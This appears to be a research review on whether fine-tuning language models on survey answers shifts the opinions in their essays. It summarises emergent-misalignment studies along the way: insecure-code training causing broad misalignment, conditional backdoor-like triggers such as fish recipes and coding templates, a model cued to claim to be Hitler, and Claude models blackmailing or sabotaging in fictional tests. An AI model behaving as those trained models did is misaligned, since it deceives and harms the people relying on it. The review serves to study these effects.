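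The controls in the insecure-code study fit this account. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises them, neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code framed as educational had the broad effect. The educational version used the same answers, but the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, so an assistant could write it without malice.

A small calculation shows how much evidence about a speaker different training data contain. Suppose that a model has only two candidates for the speaker, a committed supporter of education spending, who picks the pro-spending option 90% of the time, and an undecided resident, who picks it 50% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the supporter by one ratio for each training answer:

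odds after = odds before × Π P(answer | supporter) / P(answer | undecided)

Each pro-spending answer multiplies the odds in favour of the partisan over the undecided resident by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 357. If five of the ten answers oppose the spending, each of those five contributes a factor of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the ten together favour the undecided resident by about 165 to 1. Mixed data therefore suggest an undecided person, or a crowd of people with different views, rather than the partisan that one-sided data suggest.

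The same formula accounts for the length of the answers. If each word of a 300-word essay is 2% more likely to come from the supporter, the whole essay multiplies the odds by 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380, roughly as much as ten letters. A single letter is therefore weaker evidence than an essay, but a thousand letters that all point the same way would be strong evidence. Letters can't convey the speaker's manner, though, because a retired teacher and a union economist could both choose A on every question.

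For opinion training, speaker inference predicts that training on one-sided answer letters will shift a model's essays, given enough questions, and that training on answers matched to a divided public won't. But the formula describes what the data would justify, and gradient descent doesn't have to follow it. As the gradient at the answer position showed, a model can learn the letters without changing anything its essays depend on.

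#### Voice and persona

Graham and colleagues found evidence that the style of training data matters apart from its content. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety facts written in the style of a wellness magazine. When users expressed dangerous delusions, it scored 0.58 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the original model. A copy trained on false claims scored 0.10, so content still mattered far more than style.

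They also use the speaker to explain an odd result. The copy trained on a snobbish taste for classical music moved right on most topics but left on the environment, and they suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't fit neatly into right-wing politics. That may be true, but if researchers can choose the speaker after seeing the results, they can explain almost any pattern this way. In a fair test, people would read the training data, write down who they think is speaking, and predict the model's answers before anyone collects them.

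Speaker inference also can't explain everything that short answers teach. Jo's *Family Feud* copy learned answers of a few words from panels of 100 people, so there was no single speaker to infer. Its replies to all sorts of prompts still became shorter, and it cut off about one story in three. Jo attributes the brevity to the copy having learned to produce the end-of-reply marker early. Any comparison of short and long training answers has to separate this effect from a change in opinion.

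### Mixed data and hidden cues

To test less one-sided training data, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in different proportions and asked the trained models the eight original questions. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, so a small share of ordinary chat almost removed the effect.

The behavior was only hidden. When a system prompt asked the model to put its answer inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% after training on data with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

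The ordinary chat differed from the code in format, which may have made them easy to tell apart. In another experiment, all the training data were recipes, and only those containing fish had a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

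A model can respond to a cue's wording more than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterwards, a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also make it call itself Hitler.

Survey training data contains many cues of this kind. Suh and colleagues named a group in every prompt, and the words "Question" and "Answer" and a column of lettered options appear around every target answer. A model could learn to give Southerners' opinions after that sort of prompt without changing its other writing. That would help explain why Dierking and colleagues, whose free-form prompts kept the questionnaire instructions, found a shift that Jo didn't.

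### Similarity between training and test

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread depends on the distance between prompts. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran it on its future training data and on 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations, and recorded the numbers inside the model halfway through its processing. They averaged these numbers over the training data and measured how far each test prompt was from that average. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

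Prompts nearer the centre drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 before training. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues show the best-performing layer of each model and average the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts. Distance therefore predicts the trend better than any single answer. The judge's ratings also correlated with a person's at only 0.60.

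The format experiment is more relevant to letters and essays. Li and colleagues changed the format of three datasets but kept the content. In one, the model learned to say "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" when asked about music. In the new version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

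It's less clear which feature of the format caused this. Li and colleagues say that data written as advice, which resembles the test questions, work better than data written as code. But they also report that the effect dropped after changes in both directions, and one of the three datasets went from code to advice. If moving toward the test format also weakened the effect, similarity to the test questions can't be the whole reason. Rewriting advice as code may also remove signs of who is talking, so the speaker explanation may predict a drop too.

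#### Is it a persona at all?

Li and colleagues argue against the speaker explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with original models prompted to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, evil answers again became rarer with distance (correlation −0.75). In the prompted models, the average correlation was −0.08, so a model playing an evil character didn't follow the pattern.

They also looked inside the models for a direction that separates misaligned from ordinary answers. The directions in models trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised them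 to 15.3%.

This is good evidence against a single evil persona that every harmful dataset activates. It is weaker evidence against speaker inference, because a model may infer different speakers from different data and adopt each one more fully in contexts that resemble that data. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" for this reason. The individual values also vary widely around the average of −0.08, from −0.66 in one prompted model to +0.69 in another.

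Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed the evil ratings by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model, and distance predicted almost none of that change. This is another reason to test essays with several wordings of each request.

### Training pressure

Narrow training may spread widely because it continues after the model has learned its task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs, and three others did in one of the two.

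They then tested versions saved during training. In the seven runs that ended misaligned, the last version without statistically significant misalignment had already learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that version came after 8 of 40 steps. A small effect could have begun earlier without reaching significance, but it is clear enough that the skill came first. Saved versions were not available for GPT-4o, so they instead lowered its learning rate to 3% of the usual rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

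For opinions, the pressure explanation predicts that choices will shift before essays do, and that stopping training once the choices are right will leave the essays mostly unchanged. Jo came close to doing this, allowing up to 50 passes through the data but keeping the version that did best on held-out questions. The null result is therefore what the explanation predicts.

The results of Dierking and colleagues fit this only partly. The copies' prose kept moving toward the trained side after their choices had settled, but most of the movement came early, which leaves little room to stop training safely. One reason may be that a choice and a written opinion on the same value are much more closely related than code and violence. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar with medical training data, where the misalignment was harder to separate from the task because the two were closer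 in subject.

Pressure doesn't explain why a model would learn something broad in the first place. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) addresses this. In Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the paper, broad and narrow misalignment correspond to separate directions inside the model, and fine-tuning finds the broad one by default. Graham and colleagues describe the broad solution as easier for the model.

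This finding has a counterpart in opinion training. A general lean lowers the loss on every question only when the targets are one-sided, and a rule that applies only to lettered lists must also exclude everything else. So the finding predicts that a lean learned from one-sided training will spread beyond lettered lists, unless there is an easier shortcut, such as always answering A.

### The explanations against the known cases

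In this table, "fits" means the explanation predicts the result, and "no test" means the case doesn't test the explanation. The table uses the strong form of the length explanation, that letters carry too little information to change a model's prose.

| Case | Speaker inference | Length of answers | Format similarity | Training pressure | One-sided data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code affects chat; the same code for a class doesn't by default | Fits | No test | Partly | No test | No test |
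| Number lists affect only prompts that resemble the training | Fails | Fits | Fits | No test | No test |
| Insecure code mixed with chat shows only under coding prompts | Partly | No test | Fits | Fails | Partly |
| The effect halves when only the data format changes | Partly | No test | Partly | No test | No test |
| Slanted economics prose changes answer letters | Fits | Fits | Fails | No test | Fits |
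| One-sided option sentences change short written answers | Fits | No test | Fits | Partly | Fits |
| One-sided answer letters change prose in Llama 2 | Fits | Fails | Partly | No test | Fits |
| Letters matched to a divided public leave prose looking the same | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

All five explanations predict Jo's result, as the bottom row shows, so it can't settle which one is right. The most useful rows are those where speaker inference and format similarity make different predictions. The number lists count against the idea that the model infers a speaker who is the same everywhere, and the economics prose counts against the idea that training stays near its own format.

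The effects of narrow training can spread widely and still be strongest in the training format. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's behaviour overall and by teaching it behaviour tied to features of the training prompts. A survey-trained model would then favour the trained views slightly in all its writing and more strongly when the prompt resembles a poll. The balance between the two effects probably depends on the form of the training targets and on whether they all favour the same side, and a trainer can vary both.

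### An experiment that varies both

A trainer could add essays and mixed data to the proposed comparison of answer letters and option sentences, which uses the Pew questions of Dierking and colleagues. For each of the 345 training questions, the trainer writes the target in three forms: the letter, the full option sentence, and a 150-word essay arguing for that option. A one-sided set uses only the liberal group's answers or only the conservative group's. A mixed set uses the other group's answers for a random quarter of the questions. The trainer then trains one copy of the model on each combination of form, side, and one-sided or mixed data, for 12 copies in total.

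Each copy then answers the 374 held-out questions as letters and as essays. The measure is the gap between the average ratings of the liberal and conservative copies. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Speaker inference | Opposite copies also move apart on subjects outside politics, such as music |
| Length of answers | Essay-trained copies end furthest apart, even when they answer with letters |
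| Format similarity | Letter-trained copies are furthest apart in letters, essay-trained copies in essays |
| Training pressure | The essay gap keeps growing after the choices stop changing |
| One-sided data | The mixed copies' gap is well under half the one-sided gap |

The last prediction is about how much the gap shrinks when some of the answers are flipped. Flipping a quarter of them reduces the lean of the data from 100 points to 50, so a model that reflected its data proportionally would show half the gap. The gap should fall below half if mixed data stop a model from settling on a speaker, and stay above half if the training amplifies majorities.

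An essay provides far more training than a one-letter answer, so the trainer should save versions throughout and compare copies whose choices have moved equally far. This also provides the data for the pressure prediction. Giving essay prompts with and without the questionnaire instructions would show whether a stance appears only when those instructions are present.

Comparing two gaps is noisier than measuring one, because it involves four averages instead of two. With one essay per question, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect rises from 0.3 points for a single gap to 0.43. Results also vary between training runs. Some of the copies that Dubiński and colleagues trained on the Hitler data never claimed to be Hitler under a given prompt, while others trained the same way did so 90% of the time. Three runs of each copy, 36 in all, would be a sensible minimum. At least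 one of the models should be large, since the effects of both insecure code and slanted economics prose were weaker in small ones.

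## Can an assistant's habit of neutrality hide a trained opinion?

Jo's survey-trained model may have acquired an opinion about universal healthcare and still have written the same paragraphs about it as before. Developers usually train chat models to balance views on contested issues, or to decline to give an opinion, before any survey training. The masking hypothesis is that this neutrality norm determines how the model's replies about healthcare read, so a change in its stance may not show in them. The rival hypothesis is that the survey training changed only which letter the model picks, so there is no new opinion to hide. Both predict essays that look the same before and after survey training, so we can't tell from unchanged essays which is right.

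A habit of neutrality can hide a trained opinion from a test even if the model sometimes takes a side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model balances both sides in 90% of its replies about education spending and takes a side in the other 10%, for and against equally often. After one-sided training, 90% of the replies that take a side favour the spending, but the model still takes a side only 10% of the time. Out of 100 replies, the number in favour rises from 5 to 9, and a tester would need about 630 replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If another kind of request got the model to take a side 90% of the time, the number in favour would rise from 45 to 81, and about 25 replies from each version would be enough. A model that had learned only which answer letters to choose would stay at 5 under the first request and 45 under the second.

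So masking predicts a trained effect that grows as the request leaves less room for neutrality.

### What developers ask for

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 version contains the rule "Assume an objective point of view". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists this rule at user level, next to one about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines. Neutrality is therefore a default, and a user can ask for a one-sided essay.

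Anthropic trains its Claude models to give opposing political viewpoints equal depth and quality of analysis, according to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company also rewrote Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to discourage unsolicited political opinions. The system prompt is part of the chat product rather than the model's parameters, so a researcher who fine-tunes a model and queries it directly may see less neutrality than ordinary users do.

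### How they measure it

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the replies for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero.

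OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about replies to contested questions. The results by type of prompt are more useful. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the largest effect. When bias did appear, the model most often gave a personal opinion, covered the sides unequally or echoed the user's emotion. If neutrality weakens under pressure, a trained opinion should appear first in replies to charged prompts. A copy trained toward liberal answers should be easier to sway with a charged liberal prompt than a copy trained toward conservative answers.

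To measure political bias, Anthropic sends a model the same request from each side of an issue and has another model compare the replies. AINews lists three measures: even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing perspectives, and refusals. According to Fortune, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In an April 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the results depend partly on the grader, so gaps of a few points between companies' models probably mean little. As a grader, Claude seemed to put more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two replies matched in substance and presentation.

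A model can score high on these pairs and still have a lean. It could write equally good essays for and against education spending on request, yet favour the spending whenever a user left the choice open. But the pairs can expose some trained opinions. Dierking and colleagues' Llama-3.1 copies argued much better for the trained side than against it, so they would probably have done badly on paired requests about those values. A tester could run Anthropic's published prompts on a survey-trained model and on its original. If the trained model was less even-handed than the original and wrote better essays for the trained side, that would be evidence of a trained opinion, even if its unprompted essays stayed balanced.

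### How easily the habit gives way

Models don't stay neutral on every disputed question. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tests models on issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to legalise sex work or close nuclear power stations. The answer options form a five-point scale from support for one policy to support for the other, so the only neutral answer is indifference. Both large and small models seldom chose it. Their answers were often incoherent, but when they took a stance, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree.

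Either the topics or the scale could explain this. Nuclear power may not trigger the neutrality norm the way abortion does. Or the norm may not apply to answers on a scale, which leaves no room for arguments on both sides. In that case, a model that supports nuclear power on the scale might still write a balanced essay about it.

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) provides some evidence that the topic affects whether a model stays neutral. Nine models were asked, in neutrally worded prompts, to choose between two positions on contested American issues, and software was used to identify the chosen position in each reply. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4, however, refused to choose in 37.8% of its replies about legalising abortion, 68.9% about sanctuary cities and 83.3% about gun control. A model can evidently stay neutral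 even when asked to choose, if the issue is partisan enough.

When Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the question, the Claude models refused far less often, even if the arguments were evenly balanced. A user who pastes two newspaper articles into the chat might therefore get a stance they couldn't get by asking directly. The effect of context is hard to predict, though. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which tested models on Swiss politics, reports that added context made Gemini refuse less often and Grok more often.

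A model's neutrality also depends on the role its prompt assigns. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave nuanced answers to open, contested questions but tended to take a stance when they acted as judges or debaters. Five models also judged answers to six sets of such questions, either one answer at a time or two side by side. In 28 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, neutrality scores were higher when the model judged answers singly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on one set of questions with conflicting evidence, the score was 59.7 for single answers and 0.7 for pairs. Comparing two answers resembles answering a forced-choice question, so this effect may be one reason chat models' choices and essays differ even without survey training.

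Habits other than neutrality could also hide an opinion. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used preference optimization to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings of chatbot replies from a dataset covering 1,500 people in 75 countries. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a representation of each individual. The researchers then had 530 of the same people talk to four models without saying which was which: the two trained versions, the original, and a version that received information about the user in its prompt. People preferred the two trained versions, which were also wordier, more likely to try to build a relationship, and more sycophantic (inclined to please the user by agreeing).

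A sycophantic model could support more school spending when a parent asks and oppose it when a landlord complains about tax, whatever its survey training had favoured. Its prose would look neutral when averaged over such users, so each test prompt should have three versions, in which the user hints at support, hints at opposition or gives no hint.

### Does masking explain the conflicting results?

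Masking could help explain why free-form answers shifted most on everyday conflicts of value, where assistants readily give advice, rather than on Jo's contested political topics. It also fits the weaker effect on prose that Graham and colleagues found after training in an assistant's tone, since the same copies' choices changed almost as much as before. But one-sided training alone could explain the difference between the two studies.

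The habit of neutrality may also be too fragile to hide much. Training on sports team preferences, with no politics in the data, made a model that usually disclaimed personal opinions say that it opposed gay marriage. If survey training weakens neutrality in the same way, it makes the model more willing to state opinions while also teaching it a new one. A tester who compares only one trained copy with its original could then mistake lost neutrality for transfer.

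### What remains inside a neutral model

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked for partisan information inside a model whose prose is balanced. It compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it for chat, using a classifier from earlier work. That classifier had learned to distinguish Republican and Democratic members of Congress using the chat version's internal activations on 190,491 of their tweets. The classifier defines a direction inside the model, and a text's position along that direction is its partisan score, with positive scores on the Republican side.

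Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings, some political and some about subjects like cooking steak. The scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 before chat training and only from −0.01 to 0.39 afterwards. The prose changed in a similar way. The original version continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", while the chat version called the topic complex and sensitive and listed arguments on each side.

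In a second experiment, Tam added partisan directions to the models' internal numbers while they wrote. One direction, linked to tweets attacking Joe Biden, made the original version call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat version still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that chat training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the text.

"Cuts" is probably too strong. Adding those directions moved the partisan score by at most 1.5, while a push of the same nominal strength along the classifier's own direction moved it by 12. In the earlier work, pushing along that full direction did make the chat version write partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong party. Tam also points out that the partisan scores shifted identically in both versions, but this follows from adding the same numbers to each, so it isn't evidence about what the models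 retained.

A larger problem with using Tam's result to support the masking hypothesis is that a model can know how to tell a Republican tweet from a Democratic one without leaning either way. The original version supported abortion rights in one reply and called Medicare for All "a disaster" in another. Tam's experiment suggests that chat training can suppress a model's partisan writing without removing its knowledge of partisanship. It doesn't show that an opinion learned from survey answers would persist in the same way, because nobody had trained this model on opinions.

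### Tests that could separate masking from absence

All the tests below use two copies trained in opposite directions and a control copy. Unlike a neutral request for an essay, these tests should give different results under the two hypotheses.

| Test | If neutrality hides the opinion | If the model learned only the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same survey training to a model without chat training | The two copies' essays take different sides | The essays look alike |
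| Ask the chat model to take a clear side, without naming one | The copies choose different sides | The copies choose alike |
| Ask for a letter in the name of an invented author | The authors' views differ between copies | The authors' views are alike |
| Measure the copies' internal numbers while they write balanced essays | The copies differ along a direction for that issue | No consistent difference |

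Models without chat training lack an assistant's habit of neutrality, but they tend to adopt the voice that the prompt suggests. Tam's original version wrote as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when the opening mentioned it. The prompts should therefore open with wording that no side would claim, and the tester needs many samples from each one. A difference between the models with and without chat training wouldn't by itself prove that neutrality hides a trained opinion, because survey training may affect the two differently, as it did for Llama-2-7B in the study by Suh and colleagues.

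Asking a model to take a clear side overrides the default that OpenAI describes, but it also makes the test more like a forced-choice question. If the model has to open with "Congress should spend more" or "Congress should spend less", the rest of the essay may follow from a choice like the ones it was trained on. A tester can reduce this problem by asking for a stance only after several paragraphs of background, or by scoring the strength of the arguments separately from the side the model takes.

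Ghost-writing gives a trained opinion more room to show. A user might ask for a letter to a newspaper about the school budget, signed by a retired bus driver named Ruth Keller. The norm against an assistant giving its own opinion shouldn't apply, because the letter is in Ruth's voice. The request also doesn't force a yes-or-no answer, but the model still has to choose a position for her. Any model may infer one from her age and job, so the tester should use many invented authors and give every copy the same ones.

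Internal measurements need the most care. In Tam's study, the chat version's average score was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), although its replies were balanced. Tam traced 68% of the score to a constant that reflects the collection of tweets, and most of the rest to a feature that responds to formal, numbered writing. A tester would have been wrong to read that score as a hidden opinion. Comparing oppositely trained copies cancels such constants, but even a consistent difference would only show that the copies process the issue differently. To show that the difference affects writing, the tester would have to shift one copy's internal numbers toward the other's and see whether the essays change when the request allows a stance.

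Two of the experiments on opinion-trained models come close to these tests. Weeber and colleagues found that their left- and right-trained copies differed when asked for opinionated summaries. They didn't also ask for summaries without requiring an opinion, so their result can't show whether neutrality would have hidden the difference. Adilazuarda and colleagues gave the same survey training to models with and without chat training, and only the version without it improved at judging offensiveness. We would expect this if neutrality were masking a trained opinion, but judging whether a message is offensive leaves little room for a habit of balancing to affect the answer.

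The copies that Dierking and colleagues trained on Pew questions would suit a direct test, since they reliably chose their own group's answers in multiple-choice form. Each copy could answer the held-out political questions in prose twice, once freely and once with an instruction to take a side, and a judge could rate both sets. If the liberal and conservative copies ended up 0.2 points apart on the seven-point scale in the free answers and 2 points apart when told to take a side, neutrality would be hiding most of the trained difference. A gap near zero in both sets would support the view that the copies had learned only to choose answers, especially if the letters they ghost-wrote also looked alike.

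## Do written reasons in the training data improve transfer?

If answer labels alone teach a model too little about arguing for a side, a trainer could add a sentence or two of justification to each survey answer, so that the loss covers both the opinion and the defense of it. Most survey fine-tuning leaves out these justifications. For example, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) lets prompted models reason before they predict a respondent's answer but fine-tunes its models on answer labels alone.

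### One answer in three versions

The table shows three ways to write the training target for Jo's education question when the trained answer is "A top priority". The reason is invented.

| Version | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|
| Label only | A |
| Label, then reason | A. Poorer districts can't raise enough in local taxes to pay good teachers, so the money has to come from Washington. |
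| Reason, then label | Poorer districts can't raise enough in local taxes to pay good teachers, so the money has to come from Washington. My answer is A. |

The reason adds about 25 tokens, including words like "districts" and "teachers" that an essay on school funding would also use. It also makes the training format more like an essay, and training in a format closer to the test format seems to help with factual problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard open-ended problems in easier formats, trained a model on correct worked solutions to the rewritten versions, and tested it on the originals. The model solved 11.1% of the originals after training on four-option questions, 15.5% after ten-option questions and 18.9% after fill-in-the-blank questions.

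The two versions with a reason use nearly the same words but train different things. Suppose the original model is undecided, so it picks A half the time and argues for the spending half the time. Suppose also that when it writes both a label and a reason, they agree 95% of the time. If the label comes first, the loss for taking the trained side is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, at the letter. The model then writes its reason after the letter, so the loss for arguing for the same side is only −ln 0.95, or 0.05. Nearly all the loss for taking a side is therefore at the letter, and the rest of the example mostly teaches the model to defend whichever letter it has just written.

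The total is 0.74 in either order, but if the reason comes first, the 0.69 falls on the reason, which the model must write from the question alone, as it would an essay. Reason-first training should therefore shift essays more, though nobody seems to have compared the two orders on opinions.

Written reasons make it harder to match a distribution of answers. A trainer can set the target for the letter A to 54%, but each written reason supports one answer, so the trainer has to collect many reasons and include them in the right proportions. Each reason also makes the letter after it almost certain, which fits what Liu, Xu and colleagues saw when their models reasoned before choosing.

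### Whose reasons, and how many

The cheapest way to get reasons is to have a language model write them, but its arguments then enter the training data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) warns that models that generate training data could embed their values in it without developers noticing. A model that always defended education spending by citing economic growth would pass that habit on to the model trained on its reasons, even if every answer label came from a real poll.

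The choice of reason can also decide which other opinions change. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on identical chats that expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the pro-American copy endorsed more pro-American political positions. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and including both in the same data isn't enough. A reason attached to a survey answer should therefore explain why the answer follows from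 it.

Giving only one reason for each answer also misrepresents the people polled. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one recorded preference can rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. If every training example that calls education a top priority gives employers' need for skilled workers as the reason, the training data doesn't show that other people chose that answer to help poor children.

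Some evidence suggests that people's own reasons contain information that model-written ones lack. For *PrimeX* (2025), Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek had 858 US residents answer 30 Pew questions and explain nine of their answers. Given a person's demographic details and those nine answers, GPT-4o predicted 45.2% of the person's other answers correctly. Adding the person's explanations raised this to 48.1%, while adding explanations written by a copy of GPT-4o trained on other respondents' explanations raised it only to 46.3%. When the explained answers came from a different survey, neither kind of explanation helped much. The explanations were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn by training on them.

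### Survey answers with and without reasons

The closest test on survey data is by Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to predict the most popular answer to OpinionQA questions among a named group, such as liberals. They trained one copy of each model on the answers alone and another to write a reason before its answer, using reasons from GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini chose the wrong answer, they gave it the right one and asked it to write a rationalization. They trained a third copy with reinforcement learning, letting it write its own reasons and rewarding it only for a correct final answer.

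The table gives accuracy on held-out data. Balanced accuracy gives each answer category equal weight, so common answers don't dominate.

| Training | Llama 3, accuracy | Llama 3, balanced | Qwen2.5, accuracy | Qwen2.5, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 67.7% | 67.5% | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini's reasons, then answers | 65.8% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the model's own reasons | 72.3% | 74.5% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

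Models trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasons were always less accurate than models trained on answers alone, but Qwen's balanced accuracy rose by five points. Zhang and colleagues' claim that these models always did worse therefore holds only for plain accuracy. Reasons written by people did slightly better. On Value Kaleidoscope, where the model decides whether a given value supports or opposes an action in a moral situation, they raised accuracy from 77.1% to 78.7% for Llama and from 78.8% to 79.4% for Qwen, while GPT-4.1 Mini's reasons lowered accuracy for both models.

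The researchers checked whether the reasons matched the answers, but didn't rate the stance of the reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each survey question and the reason from a trained Llama model, without seeing the group's name, and guessed which answer the model had given. It guessed correctly for 94.6% of the reasons from the copy trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's text, but for only 70.3% from the reinforcement learning copy. The researchers read 20 of that copy's mismatched reasons on moral situations, and every one weighed more than one side. So the copy that chose best wrote the least clearly one-sided reasons. If its essays were similar, a tester might find less of the trained stance in them than in the weaker copy's essays.

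### Explanations against demonstrations

Developers have more experience with teaching reasons for values than for poll answers. In an early example, *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024), Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues split IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines into 78 passages. They had a larger model write questions and answers based on the passages, along with pairs of answers that followed or contradicted the text, and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the results. When another model compared written answers, this version won 61.5% of its comparisons, against 52.4% for a version that had trained on the raw text and could look up a relevant passage. For the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the figures were 64.0% and 49.7%. The same generator wrote the training and test questions, which probably favoured the method. The researchers also didn't train a version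 on verdicts alone, so their results can't separate the effect of explanations from that of extra practice in answering.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts also resisted but more often explained its ethical reasons, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

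A different dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best results with only 3 million tokens. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the company's principles more closely, the rate was 19%. The rewriting and the added instructions may each have improved other things besides the reasons. Both sides of the comparison contained written replies, but a survey label contains no prose, so adding reasons to it is a much bigger change than improving the reasons in a transcript. These tests also measured actions rather than the stance of an essay.

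De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) controlled the text more tightly in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with boxed final answers, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other prompts, such as requests for gift ideas.

| Training text | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Solutions with boxed answers | 10.3% |
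| The same, after a neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set | 62.5% |
| The same, after a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with that sentence but no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The last row suggests that the stated rule can produce the behaviour without direct training on it. But a sentence that didn't mention boxes also produced most of the effect, and the researchers can't explain why. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. In an experiment that compared reasons only with bare labels, the effect of adding any sentence could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the reasons.

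Boxing is a formatting habit, but the same study found a similar pattern for concern about animal welfare. Copies trained on advice that gave animal welfare as a reason expressed more concern for animals in new situations than copies trained on the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 produced a stronger trait than rewrites by the model being trained, but they also reduced the trained model's accuracy on difficult science questions. A trainer who uses a stronger model to write survey reasons may face the same trade-off.

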